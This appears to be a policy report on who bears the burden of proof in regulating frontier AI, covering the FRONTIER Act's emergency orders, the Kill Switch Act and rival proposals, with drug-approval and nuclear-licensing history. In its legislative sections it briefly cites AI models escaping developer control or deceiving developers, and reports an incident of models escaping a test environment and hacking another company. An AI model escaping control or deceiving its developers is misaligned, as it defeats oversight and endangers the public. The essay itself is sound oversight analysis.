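Suppose five companies each release four frontier models a year, and one of the 20 is dangerous. A 45-day review of every model would cause a total of 900 days of delay. If officials suspend only models they have reason to think are dangerous, companies can release the safe ones without delay. The public benefits from this only if officials notice the dangerous model in time.

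Officials who can stop a model after release also need less certainty beforehand that it is safe, because they can limit the harm. In the earlier example, with a possible harm H of 99 times the benefit B, the model had to be more than 99 percent likely to be safe. If officials could shut down an unsafe model after a fifth of that harm, H would fall to 19.8 times B, and the required probability to 19.8/20.8, or about 95 percent. This argument holds for a model on its developer's own servers, but not for published weights or for an attacker who needs the model only once.

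Officials who must justify each block also have fewer ways to abuse their position. They cannot punish a company by ignoring its application, because the model can launch unless they make a written accusation that others can check.

Finally, Congress could collect evidence before choosing stricter regulation. The FRONTIER Act would require the Commerce Department to review every incident report developers file and send Congress anonymized totals each year, starting in January 2028. Lawmakers would then have some idea how often models escape control or deceive their developers, though the worst incident could happen before the first report is due.

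### Emergency orders under the FRONTIER Act

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, sponsored the bill, H.R. 9925, with Lori Trahan and others in July 2026. It grew out of the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft of nearly 300 pages, according to the Foundation for American Innovation. *Congress moves at tech pace* describes seven weeks of revision in which the sponsors removed sections on the workforce, cybersecurity and research.

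The Secretary of Commerce's power to suspend a model depends on the term "imminent catastrophic risk". In the text introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives, a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that the model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve one of three things:

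- help with a biological, chemical, nuclear, radiological or cyber weapon that is not publicly available
- a cyberattack or serious crime that the model commits without meaningful human oversight
- the model's escape from the control of its developer or user

A risk can meet the bill's "imminent" condition before any disaster is close, because the bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" one. A model that reliably helps novices culture a deadly pathogen would arguably qualify even if nobody had yet tried to build a weapon with it.

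Anthropic defended Fable 5 in June by saying that other models could do the same things, but that defense might not have worked under this definition. The bill's exclusion for public information applies only if the information is available from a source other than an AI model of this kind. The definition separately counts help with a weapon only if the help is not publicly available, which seems to excuse help that anyone can get from a rival's model.

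The Secretary would first issue a provisional order, normally after giving the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem. If the danger is too urgent for that, the Secretary can issue the order first. Suppose the department serves an order on March 1.

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| March 1 | The provisional order takes effect |
| March 11 | Last day for the developer to request a hearing |
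| April 10 | Last day for the department to decide, if the developer made its request on March 11 |
| April 15 | The provisional order lapses unless a final order has replaced it |
| July 9 | A final order issued on April 10 lapses unless the Secretary renews it |

An understaffed agency, which would delay releases under licensing, could let a block lapse here. If the department fails to decide after a timely request for a hearing, it cannot issue a final order, and the developer may release the model again. The Secretary could not issue another provisional order on the same facts. A final order could continue indefinitely through renewals, but each would last at most 90 days and need a new written finding.

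*FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), the sponsors' summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, emphasizes that the Secretary bears the burden of proof at the hearing. That burden is lighter than it looks, because the Secretary also decides the outcome and would choose any hearing officer. The bill requires "adequate evidence" but doesn't define it. Even if ambiguous test results favored the developer, it would be arguing its case to the department that had ordered the suspension.

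Except on constitutional claims, courts could not review a provisional order until the Secretary had issued a final one. The developer could then sue in the federal district court in Washington, which would have to set a schedule within 10 days. The order would normally stay in force during the case, and the judge could set it aside only if it was arbitrary, capricious or otherwise unlawful. The developer would have to show that the department acted unreasonably, which is harder than showing that its model is probably safe. Violating an order could cost $10 million a day, and a person who did so willfully could go to prison for up to 10 years.

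Even so, the developer would get much more than Anthropic got in June. The department would have to hand over the information it relied on, state what would end the order, and notify Congress within three days. The FRONTIER Act would also make these orders the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Anthropic could have used that clause to challenge the June 12 letter. But the Commerce Department could have answered that it was worried about foreign intelligence services or a danger short of catastrophe, which the clause doesn't cover. Officials with a weak case might therefore prefer to give a vaguer reason.

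### Who holds the evidence

Officials can prove a danger only if they know about it, and the developer has the model, the test results and the engineers who understand them. Congress created a similar problem when it put the burden of proof on the government for industrial chemicals and dietary supplements. The developer also has less reason to pay for a larger study if the first is ambiguous, because the model stays on the market while the danger is unproven.

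To try to fix this, the FRONTIER Act would require each very large developer to hire an independent verification organization, licensed by the Commerce Department, and give it access to records, staff and systems. The organization would judge whether the developer's precautions are good enough that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks, given the probability and size of each. This is close to the comparison between pB and (1 − p)H. The organization would report at least every six months to the department and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not soften a bad report first. If it found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to tell the Secretary. The department could also demand an extra assessment at any time.

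The evaluators would cover internal use of models as well as releases. Large developers would also have to send the department a summary of the risks from internal use, normally every three months.

Three features of the July text weaken this arrangement. First, a developer below the "very large" thresholds would need only an annual audit of whether it had followed its own safety plan, so it could pass with a poor plan. Second, very large developers would have up to a year to hire an evaluator after the department licensed the first one with room for a client. The department would have 180 days to write its rules but no deadline for granting that license, so an understaffed office could delay the whole system. Third, the developer would choose and pay its evaluator, which gives evaluators a commercial reason to be lenient. The department could revoke the license of an evaluator whose verified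 models turned out to be unsafe, but often only after the harm had occurred.

Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* argues that the government should do the checking at first because no private market for it exists yet. Private evaluators could gradually take over, with government approval. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) adds that with only about five frontier labs, government testing could be faster and more independent. It also criticizes a framework in which the federal testing center, CAISI, would have to evaluate each model before release but could not block it. Developers could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline, so the requirement's effect would depend on the center's staffing. Such testing would still give officials their own evidence for a later emergency order.

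Trahan's November revisions address two of the gaps. The government would assign evaluators, so developers could not shop for a lenient one. The department could also issue corrective orders. Under the July text, a developer had 14 days to describe its response to an evaluator's recommendations, but nothing clearly required it to carry them out. If an evaluator found weak safeguards but no imminent catastrophe, the department might have had no remedy. Corrective orders are milder than suspensions, so officials will probably use them more readily.

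Employees are another possible source of evidence. Americans for Responsible Innovation objected in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* that the July bill gave whistleblowers no way to report violations. Any member of the public, including an employee, could confidentially report a safety incident. But an employee who knew that the company had skipped a required test would have no incident to report, and the bill contained no protection against being fired.

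The July bill would also have stopped states from imposing new obligations on developers to disclose catastrophic risks, undergo outside audits or report incidents. The audit provision covered any state rule requiring approval before release, so states could not have tried their own licensing. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) had called the June draft the best federal framework yet proposed but judged it worse than nothing because it overrode so much state law. Trahan's revised bill would leave stronger state laws in place.

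### The SAFE AI Act and the AI Kill Switch Act

Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released an outline of the SAFE AI Act on November 19, 2026. Like the FRONTIER Act, it combines safety plans, incident reports and outside checks with a power to stop dangerous models. In her office's announcement, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), Jacobs described a "targeted emergency authority" for models that pose "a serious and immediate danger". On its face, that standard is broader than the FRONTIER Act's because a danger can be serious without threatening 50 people or $1 billion in property. It may also be narrower, because the danger has to be immediate.

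Maloy said in the same announcement that companies should be able to show "they've done their homework" before their systems are widely used. A developer could meet this apparent burden by showing that it had followed the required steps, as under the 2023 Blumenthal-Hawley framework, while the government would still have to establish the danger before using its emergency power. The sponsors promised due process and were still asking experts for advice on the text.

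An order to shut down a model is useless if the company cannot carry it out, so the AI Kill Switch Act would require developers of the most advanced systems to keep the ability to slow, suspend or shut them down. The Department of Homeland Security could order developers to use that ability in certain emergencies, including a loss of control. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the bill on July 23, days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and hacked another AI company, Hugging Face.

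Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports that the bill would fine companies up to $2 million a day for lacking a kill switch and up to $20 million a day for disobeying a shutdown order. The Department of Homeland Security's cybersecurity agency would decide which companies, models and incidents the law covers, so the conditions for a shutdown order depend heavily on rules that nobody has written. The department would consult the Commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence before giving an order, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026). The switch would not affect copies of a model that other people had already downloaded.

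The Kill Switch Act would conflict with the July version of the FRONTIER Act. The FRONTIER Act's exclusivity clause would make a Homeland Security order unenforceable if it was issued because of an imminent catastrophic risk, unless the Kill Switch Act expressly referred to that clause. A model escaping human control is a likely reason for using the powers in either bill, so the drafters would have to decide which department is in charge.

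### A judge before the block or after it

Anthropic's preferred bill would put more of the burden on the government, which could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Evaluators would not need a license. Politico published the confidential draft on October 16, 2026, after the company had been circulating it in Congress. The Next Web reported that safety advocates considered the draft weaker than the main bill already before Congress. It also reported that Anthropic promised to rewrite a provision overriding some state laws because its wording was "not precise enough".

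Requiring the government to go to court before blocking a model would protect a developer from political pressure better than a hearing inside the Commerce Department, since a federal judge does not work for the president. After the June export controls, Anthropic had a good reason to want this protection, as well as an obvious commercial interest. A federal judge can issue a temporary restraining order within hours, but the government would need to have its evidence ready that day. If an evaluator's first worrying result were ambiguous, officials couldn't hold the model back while they waited for a second result.

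Senators Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar discussed the reverse order in September. Under the terms that Stan relayed from Reuters, the government would block a model first, and the company could then challenge the decision in federal court. The party that sues normally has to show that the government acted unlawfully, so the company would carry the burden of proof unless the senators wrote a different rule.

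The senators had not settled how much power the government should have or who should run the safety tests. Klobuchar wanted developers to work with government experts on testing, which would give officials some evidence of their own. Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* that AI companies and advocacy groups were commenting on text the public had not seen.

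### An industry regulator and the September accord

The industry body that Demis Hassabis proposed would split the burden of proof between itself and the firms it regulates if it closely copied FINRA, the stockbrokers' regulator. Most firms that sell securities to the public have to belong to FINRA, and a firm must show that it is fit to join. Once a firm is a member, FINRA's staff must prove a violation before FINRA can fine or expel it. The firm can appeal to the Securities and Exchange Commission and then to a federal court. FINRA does not judge whether each stock a broker sells is a good investment.

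A similar AI regulator would license the company and let it decide on most releases itself. The regulator could pay technical staff more than a government agency can, and it would know the industry well. But its members would supply its money and much of its expertise, and they might all prefer an easy test. Unless the law made membership compulsory, a developer facing expulsion could leave.

The voluntary accord that the White House and leading AI companies reached on September 29, 2026 is weaker still as law, because it gives officials no power to block a release, however good their evidence. The Federal Trade Commission can sometimes sue a company that deceives consumers by breaking a public promise, but a lawsuit filed after the release doesn't prevent it. The companies' real reason to cooperate may be the export controls that the Commerce Department used in June, which do not depend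 on the accord.

### The proposals on one scale

The table is ordered by burden of proof, from the developer having to prove safety to the government having to prove danger. Schiff's licensing bill is at the top for comparison. The Warner-Schatz-Kim bill, which has binding standards and a 45-day notice period, would come just below it.

| Proposal | Who must act | What they must show | Before whom | How fast |
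|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schiff's MONITOR Act | Developer, to get approval | That the model qualifies | Regulator in the Commerce Department | The model waits for a decision |
| FINRA-style body | Developer, to join; the body, to punish | Fitness to join; later, a violation | The body, then a federal agency and the courts | Depends on the body's rules |
| Thune-Cruz-Klobuchar draft | Government | That the model is unsafe, by an unsettled standard | Officials, then a federal court if the company sues | Unsettled |
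| AI Kill Switch Act | Homeland Security | An emergency, such as loss of control | The department itself, after consulting two others | In an emergency, with daily fines for disobeying |
| SAFE AI Act outline | Government | Serious and immediate danger | Officials, with due process still to be drafted | In an emergency |
| FRONTIER Act, July text | Secretary of Commerce | Imminent catastrophic risk, with adequate evidence | The department, then a federal court | At once, for up to 45 days before a final order |
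| Anthropic's draft | Government | Imminent catastrophic risk | A court | When the court rules |
| September accord | Nobody has power to block | No showing is enough | Nobody | Never |

The order of the middle rows is uncertain because the bills' sponsors have left so much undecided. The SAFE AI Act could fall below the FRONTIER Act if a later draft requires a hearing before an independent judge, or rise well above it if a later draft makes outside evaluation a condition of release. Trahan's bill moves up somewhat if officials can issue its corrective orders on less evidence than a suspension requires.

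The difference is clearest between the FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft, which describe the danger in nearly the same words. Given the ambiguous pathogen tests, the FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend the model on a preliminary determination and use the next few weeks to commission a better study. Under Anthropic's draft, the model would stay on sale during that study unless a judge found the first tests convincing.

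## How drug approval works and what the 1962 amendments changed

The drug approval system usually proposed as a model for AI dates from 1962, when Congress ended automatic approval and required companies to prove that their drugs worked. The FDA then applied that requirement to thousands of medicines already on sale.

### The 1938 act

Until 1938, companies could sell a medicine without showing that it was safe. According to the FDA, the maker of Elixir Sulfanilamide, the liquid antibiotic that killed more than 100 people in 1937, tested it for flavor, appearance and fragrance. The company's only offense was calling the product an "elixir", a name reserved for medicines containing alcohol, according to The Scientist's *The Elixir Tragedy, 1937*. A bill to replace the old drug law had stalled in Congress, and the deaths hastened its passage, according to *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death*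 (Ballentine, 1981).

In June 1938, Congress passed the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act (U.S. Congress, 1938), which required a company to file an application with full reports of its safety tests. The application took effect on the 60th day after filing unless officials refused it or postponed the date, to the 180th day at the latest.

Officials could refuse an application if the tests did not "show that such drug is safe", or if officials had too little information to tell. But they had to notify the company, offer it a hearing and issue an order before the deadline. After the deadline, the burden of proof moved from the company to the government, which could usually suspend the application only if new evidence showed that the drug was unsafe.

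The act did not require evidence that a drug worked. It also exempted drugs that experts were still investigating. According to the FDA, companies routinely used this exemption to send out new medicines and ask doctors to "try them out" on patients.

### Thalidomide and Frances Kelsey

In September 1960 the William S. Merrell Company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. The FDA gave the file to Frances Kelsey, a physician and pharmacologist who had joined the agency a month earlier. She thought the safety evidence was weak and pushed for more data, according to Global Health NOW.

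The 180-day limit would have run out in March 1961. Kelsey extended the review by declaring the application incomplete, and each resubmission by Merrell started a new 60-day period. She asked about nerve damage that British doctors had seen in some patients, and later whether the drug was safe in pregnancy. In November 1961 a German pediatrician linked thalidomide to severe limb defects in newborns, and Merrell withdrew its application. The drug had injured about 10,000 children worldwide.

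Kelsey succeeded because she kept finding gaps in the application before each deadline. If she had let one 60-day period lapse, Merrell could have started selling the drug.

Some Americans still took thalidomide, because Merrell had used the exemption for investigational drugs to give about 2.5 million tablets to more than 1,000 doctors. The FDA linked the drug to 17 American births of deformed infants and had to search the whole country for the remaining supplies.

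### From drug prices to proof that drugs work

Estes Kefauver, a Tennessee Democrat who chaired the Senate's antitrust subcommittee, began investigating the drug industry in December 1959, mainly over its prices. His 1961 bill would have required drug patent holders to license their competitors after three years. Congress removed the price controls before passing the bill, according to the FDA's *Celebrating 50 Years of Drug Regulations*.

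The hearings also produced evidence that many drugs did not do what their makers claimed. Doctors testified that they could not keep up with 400 new drugs a year. They also said that even a nontoxic drug can hurt patients if it doesn't work, because doctors usually prescribe it in place of an older one that does. President Kennedy told Congress in March 1962 that more than 20 percent of the new drugs listed by the American Medical Association since 1956, excluding combinations, had failed to live up to at least one claim when tested (Mintz, 1969, *FDA and Panalba*).

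Kefauver's bill was close to failing when thalidomide became front-page news in the summer of 1962. He added provisions that the FDA had drafted to prevent a similar disaster. Both houses passed the bill unanimously, and Kennedy signed it on October 10.

Thalidomide worked well as a sedative, so the 1962 amendments' most famous provision, the requirement to prove efficacy, would not have stopped it. The new rules on human trials and the end of automatic approval were more relevant to the scandal.

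### What the amendments changed

The *Drug Amendments of 1962* (U.S. Congress, 1962) forbid selling a new drug unless "an approval of an application" is in effect. The FDA has 180 days to approve the drug or offer the company a hearing, but the drug is not automatically approved if the agency misses that deadline.

| | 1938 act | After the 1962 amendments |
|---|---|---|
| What the company must show | Safety | Safety, and substantial evidence that the drug does what its label claims |
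| If the FDA does nothing | Sale from day 60 | No sale |
| Trials on people before approval | Broad exemption for drugs under investigation | Exemption on conditions, which may include animal tests first and supervised investigators |
| Patients' consent | No rule | Necessary, with two exceptions |
| Manufacturing | Grounds for refusal if methods are inadequate | A continuing duty to follow "current good manufacturing practice" |
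| After approval | No general duty to report on experience with the drug | Records and reports on patients' experience |
| Removing a drug as unsafe | Evidence must show that it is unsafe | Enough if new evidence leaves the drug "not shown to be safe" |

Substantial evidence has to come from "adequate and well-controlled investigations", so letters from satisfied doctors cannot meet the efficacy standard, however many there are. The standard is more lenient about how convincing the evidence must be. It is enough if qualified experts could "fairly and responsibly" conclude from the investigations that the drug works. A drug with two good trials in its favor can therefore meet the standard even if many specialists still doubt it, as long as other qualified experts could responsibly conclude that it works. The U.S. Supreme Court later noted that Congress had chosen "substantial" evidence over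 a "preponderance", which would have required the evidence in favor to outweigh the evidence against.

The consent rule had wide exceptions. Investigators had to tell patients that a drug was experimental and get their agreement, "except where they deem it not feasible" or against the patient's interests. The manufacturing rule was firmer. The law treats drugs as adulterated if the factory that makes them does not follow good manufacturing practice, even if no defect has been found in them.

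The FDA normally has to offer a company a hearing before withdrawing its drug from sale. The 1962 law made an exception for an "imminent hazard" and lets the cabinet secretary above the FDA suspend such a drug immediately and hold the hearing afterwards. The secretary may not delegate that power. Modern drug law therefore includes both licensing and something like the emergency orders in the FRONTIER Act.

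### The review of drugs already on sale

Between 1938 and 1962, the FDA had let 9,457 applications take effect on safety evidence alone, and about 4,000 of those drugs were still on the market. Congress treated them as approved and gave their makers two years to develop evidence of efficacy. After that, the FDA was supposed to withdraw any drug that lacked it.

The FDA did not have the staff to check the effectiveness of all the drugs it had approved before the 1962 amendments. In 1966 its commissioner, James Goddard, turned to the National Academy of Sciences, which assigned the job to 180 specialists in 30 panels. The National Academies' *The Drug Efficacy Study 1966-1969* (2013) explains that the panels used the manufacturers' submissions, the FDA's files and the medical literature. They judged each claim separately, so a drug whose label mentioned both pneumonia and sinusitis needed evidence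 for both.

The FDA's *Drug Efficacy Study Implementation (DESI)* puts the number of drugs reviewed at more than 3,400, while the Supreme Court used 4,000 and counted about 16,500 claims. The panels found no substantial evidence for 70 percent of the claims. They judged only 434 drugs effective for every use on the label, or 11 to 13 percent of the total, depending on the count.

A drug could have good evidence for one use and none for several others, so those results do not mean that 70 percent of the drugs were useless. Many companies had never run a controlled trial because the 1938 act had not required proof of efficacy. The study mostly shows how much the burden of proof mattered, because a missing trial now counted against the drug.

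Acting on the findings took far longer than making them. Besides the reviewed drugs, the FDA had to deal with copies that companies had sold without filing applications. By 1969 there were an estimated five identical or similar products for every drug with an application in effect. The agency issued one of its final decisions, on tablets combining estrogen and androgen, in May 2026, more than 63 years after Kennedy signed the law. A few proceedings are still open, and the FDA lets the drugs involved stay on the market until they are resolved.

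A company waiting for its first approval loses money while the agency deliberates, but the maker of a doubtful drug already on sale keeps earning money during a review and so has a reason to prolong it. An AI licensing law would create the same incentive if it let existing models stay in use until officials had reviewed them.

### The fight over Panalba

The hardest early fight was over Panalba, an Upjohn Company capsule that combined the antibiotics tetracycline and novobiocin. The FDA had certified it as safe and effective in 1956. Antibiotics were regulated under a separate section of the drug law, which Maliha (2018), in *Obsolete to Useful to Obsolete Once Again*, describes as one of the agency's first attempts to regulate effectiveness.

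Panalba was worth prescribing only if it did more than tetracycline alone, and the 30 specialists who reviewed combinations of this kind unanimously found no good evidence that it did. Panalba also carried extra risks. Herbert Ley, by then the FDA's commissioner, expected about one patient in five to have an allergic reaction to the novobiocin, usually a rash. Upjohn had reported 12 deaths among Panalba users.

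In March 1969 an FDA inspector searching Upjohn's files found controlled studies that the company had sponsored in 1960 and earlier but had not submitted, although FDA rules required it to. In one, Panalba worked no better than tetracycline alone in 50 patients with pneumonia. In others, blood levels of each antibiotic were lower after a dose of Panalba than after that antibiotic alone. Upjohn explained that the studies allowed "no valid conclusions". The FDA got this evidence because an inspector could open the company's files, after the burden of proof had failed to bring it to light.

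Upjohn relied on Panalba's popularity instead. Upjohn and another company with a similar product used a 120-day extension to collect almost 3,500 letters of support from doctors, some of which repeated wording the companies had suggested. The FDA received ten letters supporting its position.

Upjohn's executives also met Robert Finch, the cabinet secretary who oversaw the FDA, on May 5, 1969. Four days later Ley learned by phone that Finch wanted the company to have a hearing, which would have kept Panalba on sale for months. An hour after the call, a House subcommittee investigator who didn't know about it asked to see the FDA's files. By mid-afternoon Finch had withdrawn his instruction. Finch's defenders told Mintz that Upjohn had misled Finch into believing the FDA had broken a promise to hold a hearing.

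Upjohn then sued in its home city of Kalamazoo, where a judge blocked the ban until the FDA had ruled on the company's objections. The agency rejected them and issued a final order in September. The company appealed, pointing out that 23,000 doctors regularly prescribed Panalba and that patients had received 750 million doses. In *The Upjohn Company v. Robert H. Finch* (1970), the federal appeals court for the Sixth Circuit ruled that commercial success and wide acceptance by doctors were not, by themselves, substantial evidence. It also ruled that Upjohn had no right to a full hearing, because none of its 54 documents described an adequate trial.

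On March 9, 1970, the U.S. Supreme Court refused in *Upjohn Co. v. Finch* to suspend the ban on Panalba and six related products. The FDA had announced its plan to remove the drugs from the market more than 14 months earlier. Upjohn sold about $30 million of them a year, so the delay was worth roughly $36 million in sales.

### Proper trials and the right to a hearing

The FDA published rules defining a proper trial on the day it issued its final order on Panalba. After a federal court in Delaware ruled that the agency should have let the industry comment first, the FDA reissued the rules in May 1970. Under the rules, a company had to write a plan stating the study's purpose, choose suitable patients, limit bias and explain its statistical methods. It also had to compare the drug with a placebo, another treatment, no treatment or the past course of the disease.

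Suppose 80 of 100 pneumonia patients recover after taking a combined antibiotic. The combination may be no better than one of its ingredients, because 80 of 100 similar patients might have recovered on that ingredient alone. A controlled trial measures the difference between two such groups. Under the rules, uncontrolled studies could support a claim but not establish it on their own, and the FDA would ignore isolated case reports.

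The Supreme Court considered the rules in a case about Lutrexin, a drug sold by Hynson, Westcott & Dunning for premature labor, threatened miscarriage and menstrual pain. The FDA had told Hynson years earlier that its studies were not well controlled, but had let the drug onto the market because the 1938 act required evidence only of safety. When the efficacy review reached Lutrexin, Hynson submitted a list of publications, an unpublished study and a sample testimonial letter, and later more data. The FDA refused to hold a hearing and withdrew Lutrexin's approval.

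In *Weinberger v. Hynson, Wescott & Dunning, Inc.* (1973), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the FDA's general approach, under which it may refuse a hearing when a company has plainly offered no evidence that meets the effectiveness standard on its face. The Court reasoned that the FDA could never clear the market of ineffective drugs if it had to hold a hearing on each one, and that "only paralysis would result" from fighting over each drug in court.

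But Hynson itself won its hearing, because a majority of the justices thought it had submitted enough evidence to deserve one. Lower courts also continued to check the FDA's refusals. In *Edison Pharmaceutical Company Inc v. Food and Drug Administration* (1975), a federal appeals court set aside the FDA's rejection of a new drug because the agency had not held a hearing. The Hynson ruling helped the FDA most against companies that had no controlled trials.

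### One drug from the laboratory to the pharmacy

A company with a new drug first tests it in the laboratory and on animals, to learn whether a human trial would be reasonably safe. It then asks the FDA for investigational status, which lets it ship the unapproved drug to the doctors running its trials. The first trial may begin after 30 days unless the FDA objects, although an ethics board must also agree. The company cannot sell the drug, however, until the FDA approves it. A first trial on a few dozen volunteers under medical supervision carries a much smaller total risk than sale to the public would.

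The Biotechnology Innovation Organization (an industry group) and two research firms tracked drugs in development from 2011 to 2020. The table gives their averages and applies them to a hypothetical group of 1,000 drugs that start human trials.

| Stage | Purpose | Average time | Share that succeeds | Drugs left out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 | Find a safe dose, usually in 20 to 80 people | 2.3 years | 52% | 520 |
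| Phase 2 | Look for a benefit and common side effects in up to several hundred patients | 3.6 years | 29% | 150 |
| Phase 3 | Measure benefit and harm in several hundred to several thousand patients | 3.3 years | 58% | 87 |
| Application | Obtain the FDA's approval | 1.3 years | 91% | 79 |

At these rates, the arthritis drug has about an 8 percent chance of reaching pharmacies, which would take ten and a half years of trials and review. In phase 3, the company would normally assign patients at random to the new drug or a comparison treatment, without telling them or their doctors which one they were taking. The 1962 law uses the plural "investigations", which the FDA interpreted for decades as requiring at least two convincing trials, though it has since relaxed that interpretation.

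The FDA takes 60 days to check that the application is complete. It then aims to decide within 10 months, or within six if the drug could be a major improvement on existing treatments. The agency negotiates these goals with the industry, whose fees help pay for the reviews. Its staff reanalyze the trial data, inspect factories where necessary and agree on the label with the company. If the evidence falls short, they send a letter listing the problems, and the company can fix them and apply again.

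Of the 1,000 drugs, 913 drop out before the application stage and only eight fail at that stage. Although companies abandon some of those 913 for commercial reasons, most of the filtering happens while companies are gathering the evidence needed for approval, and the FDA seldom has to issue a final refusal.

Approval doesn't settle whether a drug is safe, because trials are too small to reveal rare harms. Suppose the arthritis drug causes liver failure in one patient in 10,000 and the company tested it on 3,000 people. The chance that none of them had liver failure is 0.9999^3,000, or about 74 percent. If a million people then take the drug, about 100 will have liver failure.

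After a drug is approved, the company must keep reporting to the FDA, and has 15 days to tell the agency about a side effect that is both serious and unexpected. The FDA can require more studies or stronger warnings, and can begin withdrawing the drug.

The FDA is much less active in checking whether older drugs work. Questions about the decongestant phenylephrine surfaced in 2005 and were still unresolved in April 2026, when Undark published *A Decongestant Debate That Won’t Clear Up*. Experts told the magazine that there was little precedent for systematically reviewing and removing ineffective drugs. The main precedent is the efficacy study of the 1960s, which covered only drugs that came onto the market before the 1962 law.

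## How nuclear reactors are licensed

Because nobody can run a controlled trial of reactor meltdowns, a company that wants to operate a nuclear plant has to make its safety case mostly with calculations, component tests and the records of other plants. Congress has required companies to make a safety case since 1954, but regulators have changed how much of it a company must complete before it starts building.

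### The Atomic Energy Act of 1954

Until 1954 the federal government had a virtual monopoly on nuclear technology. Congress then opened the field to private companies. *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009* (Walker and Wellock, 2010), the official history of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), attributes this mostly to fear that Britain or the Soviet Union would take the lead in civilian reactors. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, nobody may make, possess or use a reactor without a license, with limited exceptions, according to Environmental Law Reporter's *Atomic Energy Act (including the Price-Anderson Act)*.

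Before a plant can run, the regulator must find that it will "provide adequate protection to the health and safety of the public", as the U.S. Supreme Court confirmed in *Power Reactor Development Co. v. International Union* (1961). Without that finding, the plant cannot run, the same default that has applied to drugs since 1962.

Congress did not define adequate protection, and regulators have never taken it to mean certainty. In 1956 the chairman of the government's panel of outside reactor experts told Congress that deciding whether a hazard was low enough was "a matter of competent judgment."

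The burden of proof falls on whoever is asking for a change. The NRC's *§ 2.325 Burden of proof* places it on "the applicant or the proponent of an order" unless the official in charge of the hearing decides otherwise. If a town argues that a proposed plant's flood estimates are too low, and the evidence leaves the hearing judges unsure, the company loses because it is the applicant. If the NRC's staff later order the running plant to build a higher flood wall and the company contests the order, the staff have to prove their case. Under the FRONTIER Act, the government would likewise bear the burden of proof from the day a model came out.

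### Construction permit, then operating license

Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, a company first applies for a construction permit, builds the plant, and then applies for a license to operate it. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which regulated reactors until 1975, judged each application separately because the technology was too new for general standards. Its staff reviewed the site, the design and the safety features. A group of outside experts, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, did its own review, and the commissioners decided whether to approve the application.

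A company could get a construction permit before finishing its design. The Atomic Energy Commission required only "reasonable assurance" that a plant of that general type could run at that site without undue risk. Construction could therefore start while engineers were still working on open safety questions, but the decisive safety review came after the company had spent most of the money for the plant.

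In 1954, industry witnesses complained that a company could invest heavily in a reactor and then be unable to use it. Senator Hubert Humphrey worried that the regulator would feel obliged to license a finished plant to avoid wasting the investment.

### The Fermi reactor

The first contested case tested Humphrey's fear. In January 1956 a group of utilities led by Detroit Edison applied to build the Fermi reactor on Lake Erie, about 35 miles from the center of Detroit. It was a fast breeder, which makes more nuclear fuel than it uses, and engineers knew much less about such reactors than about ordinary water-cooled ones. The advisory committee reported that it had too little information to give assurance that the reactor could run there "without public hazard". The AEC's staff were more optimistic because the company had agreed to do more tests.

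In June, before the AEC had decided whether to allow construction, its chairman, Lewis Strauss, told a House committee that the company had already spent $8 million and that he planned to attend the groundbreaking on August 8. The AEC granted a conditional permit on August 2, by three votes to one. Walker and Wellock conclude that the AEC's wish to see an advanced plant built outweighed the advisory committee's doubts.

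Three labor unions challenged the permit. After long hearings, the AEC kept it in force but conceded that nobody had "positively established" that such a reactor could run without a credible possibility of releasing significant radioactive material. A federal appeals court set the permit aside in 1960, holding that the AEC had to be as sure of the plant's safety before construction as before operation.

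The U.S. Supreme Court reversed that ruling by seven votes to two. Justice William Brennan reasoned that reactor technology was changing fast and that engineers might solve existing problems during construction. The AEC had used the same procedure for all nine of its permits for developmental power reactors, and the congressional committee that oversaw it had never objected. Brennan also pointed out that the AEC had no authority to consider the company's investment when it decided on the operating license, and the company had accepted the risk of losing all of it.

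Justice William Douglas, in dissent, did not believe that an agency could ignore a finished plant. Once the company had spent millions, he wrote, the momentum would be on its side, and "No agency wants to be the architect of a 'white elephant.'" Douglas could be right about how officials behave even if Brennan was right about what the law allowed.

After the Fermi reactor got its operating license, a loose piece of metal blocked the flow of coolant in October 1966 and part of the fuel melted, though the plant contained the damage. A stricter review in 1956 might not have caught the loose metal, so the accident does not settle whether that review was strict enough.

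At later plants, the second step could also hurt the company. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, the NRC required an evacuation plan for the area within ten miles of every plant, including those still under construction. New York refused to help plan for the Shoreham plant on Long Island, which had held a construction permit since 1973. Shoreham's owner finished the plant and got a low-power license, but eventually agreed with the state not to operate it.

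Massachusetts also refused to plan for an emergency at Seabrook, just across its border in New Hampshire. In 1988 the NRC decided to accept plans written by the utility, on the assumption that state officials would help in a real emergency. It licensed Seabrook in 1990, 17 years after the owners applied for a construction permit. The assumption was reasonable, but changing a rule so that a finished plant can open also fits Douglas's prediction.

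### The end of the Atomic Energy Commission

Congress had told the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) to make nuclear weapons, promote civilian nuclear power and protect the public from its hazards. The conflict between promoting nuclear power and protecting the public became harder to manage when utilities began ordering reactors in large numbers. Between 1965 and 1970, the AEC's regulatory staff grew by about 50 percent, while its licensing and inspection caseload grew by about 600 percent. The average construction permit review went from about a year to more than 18 months, and the industry complained bitterly.

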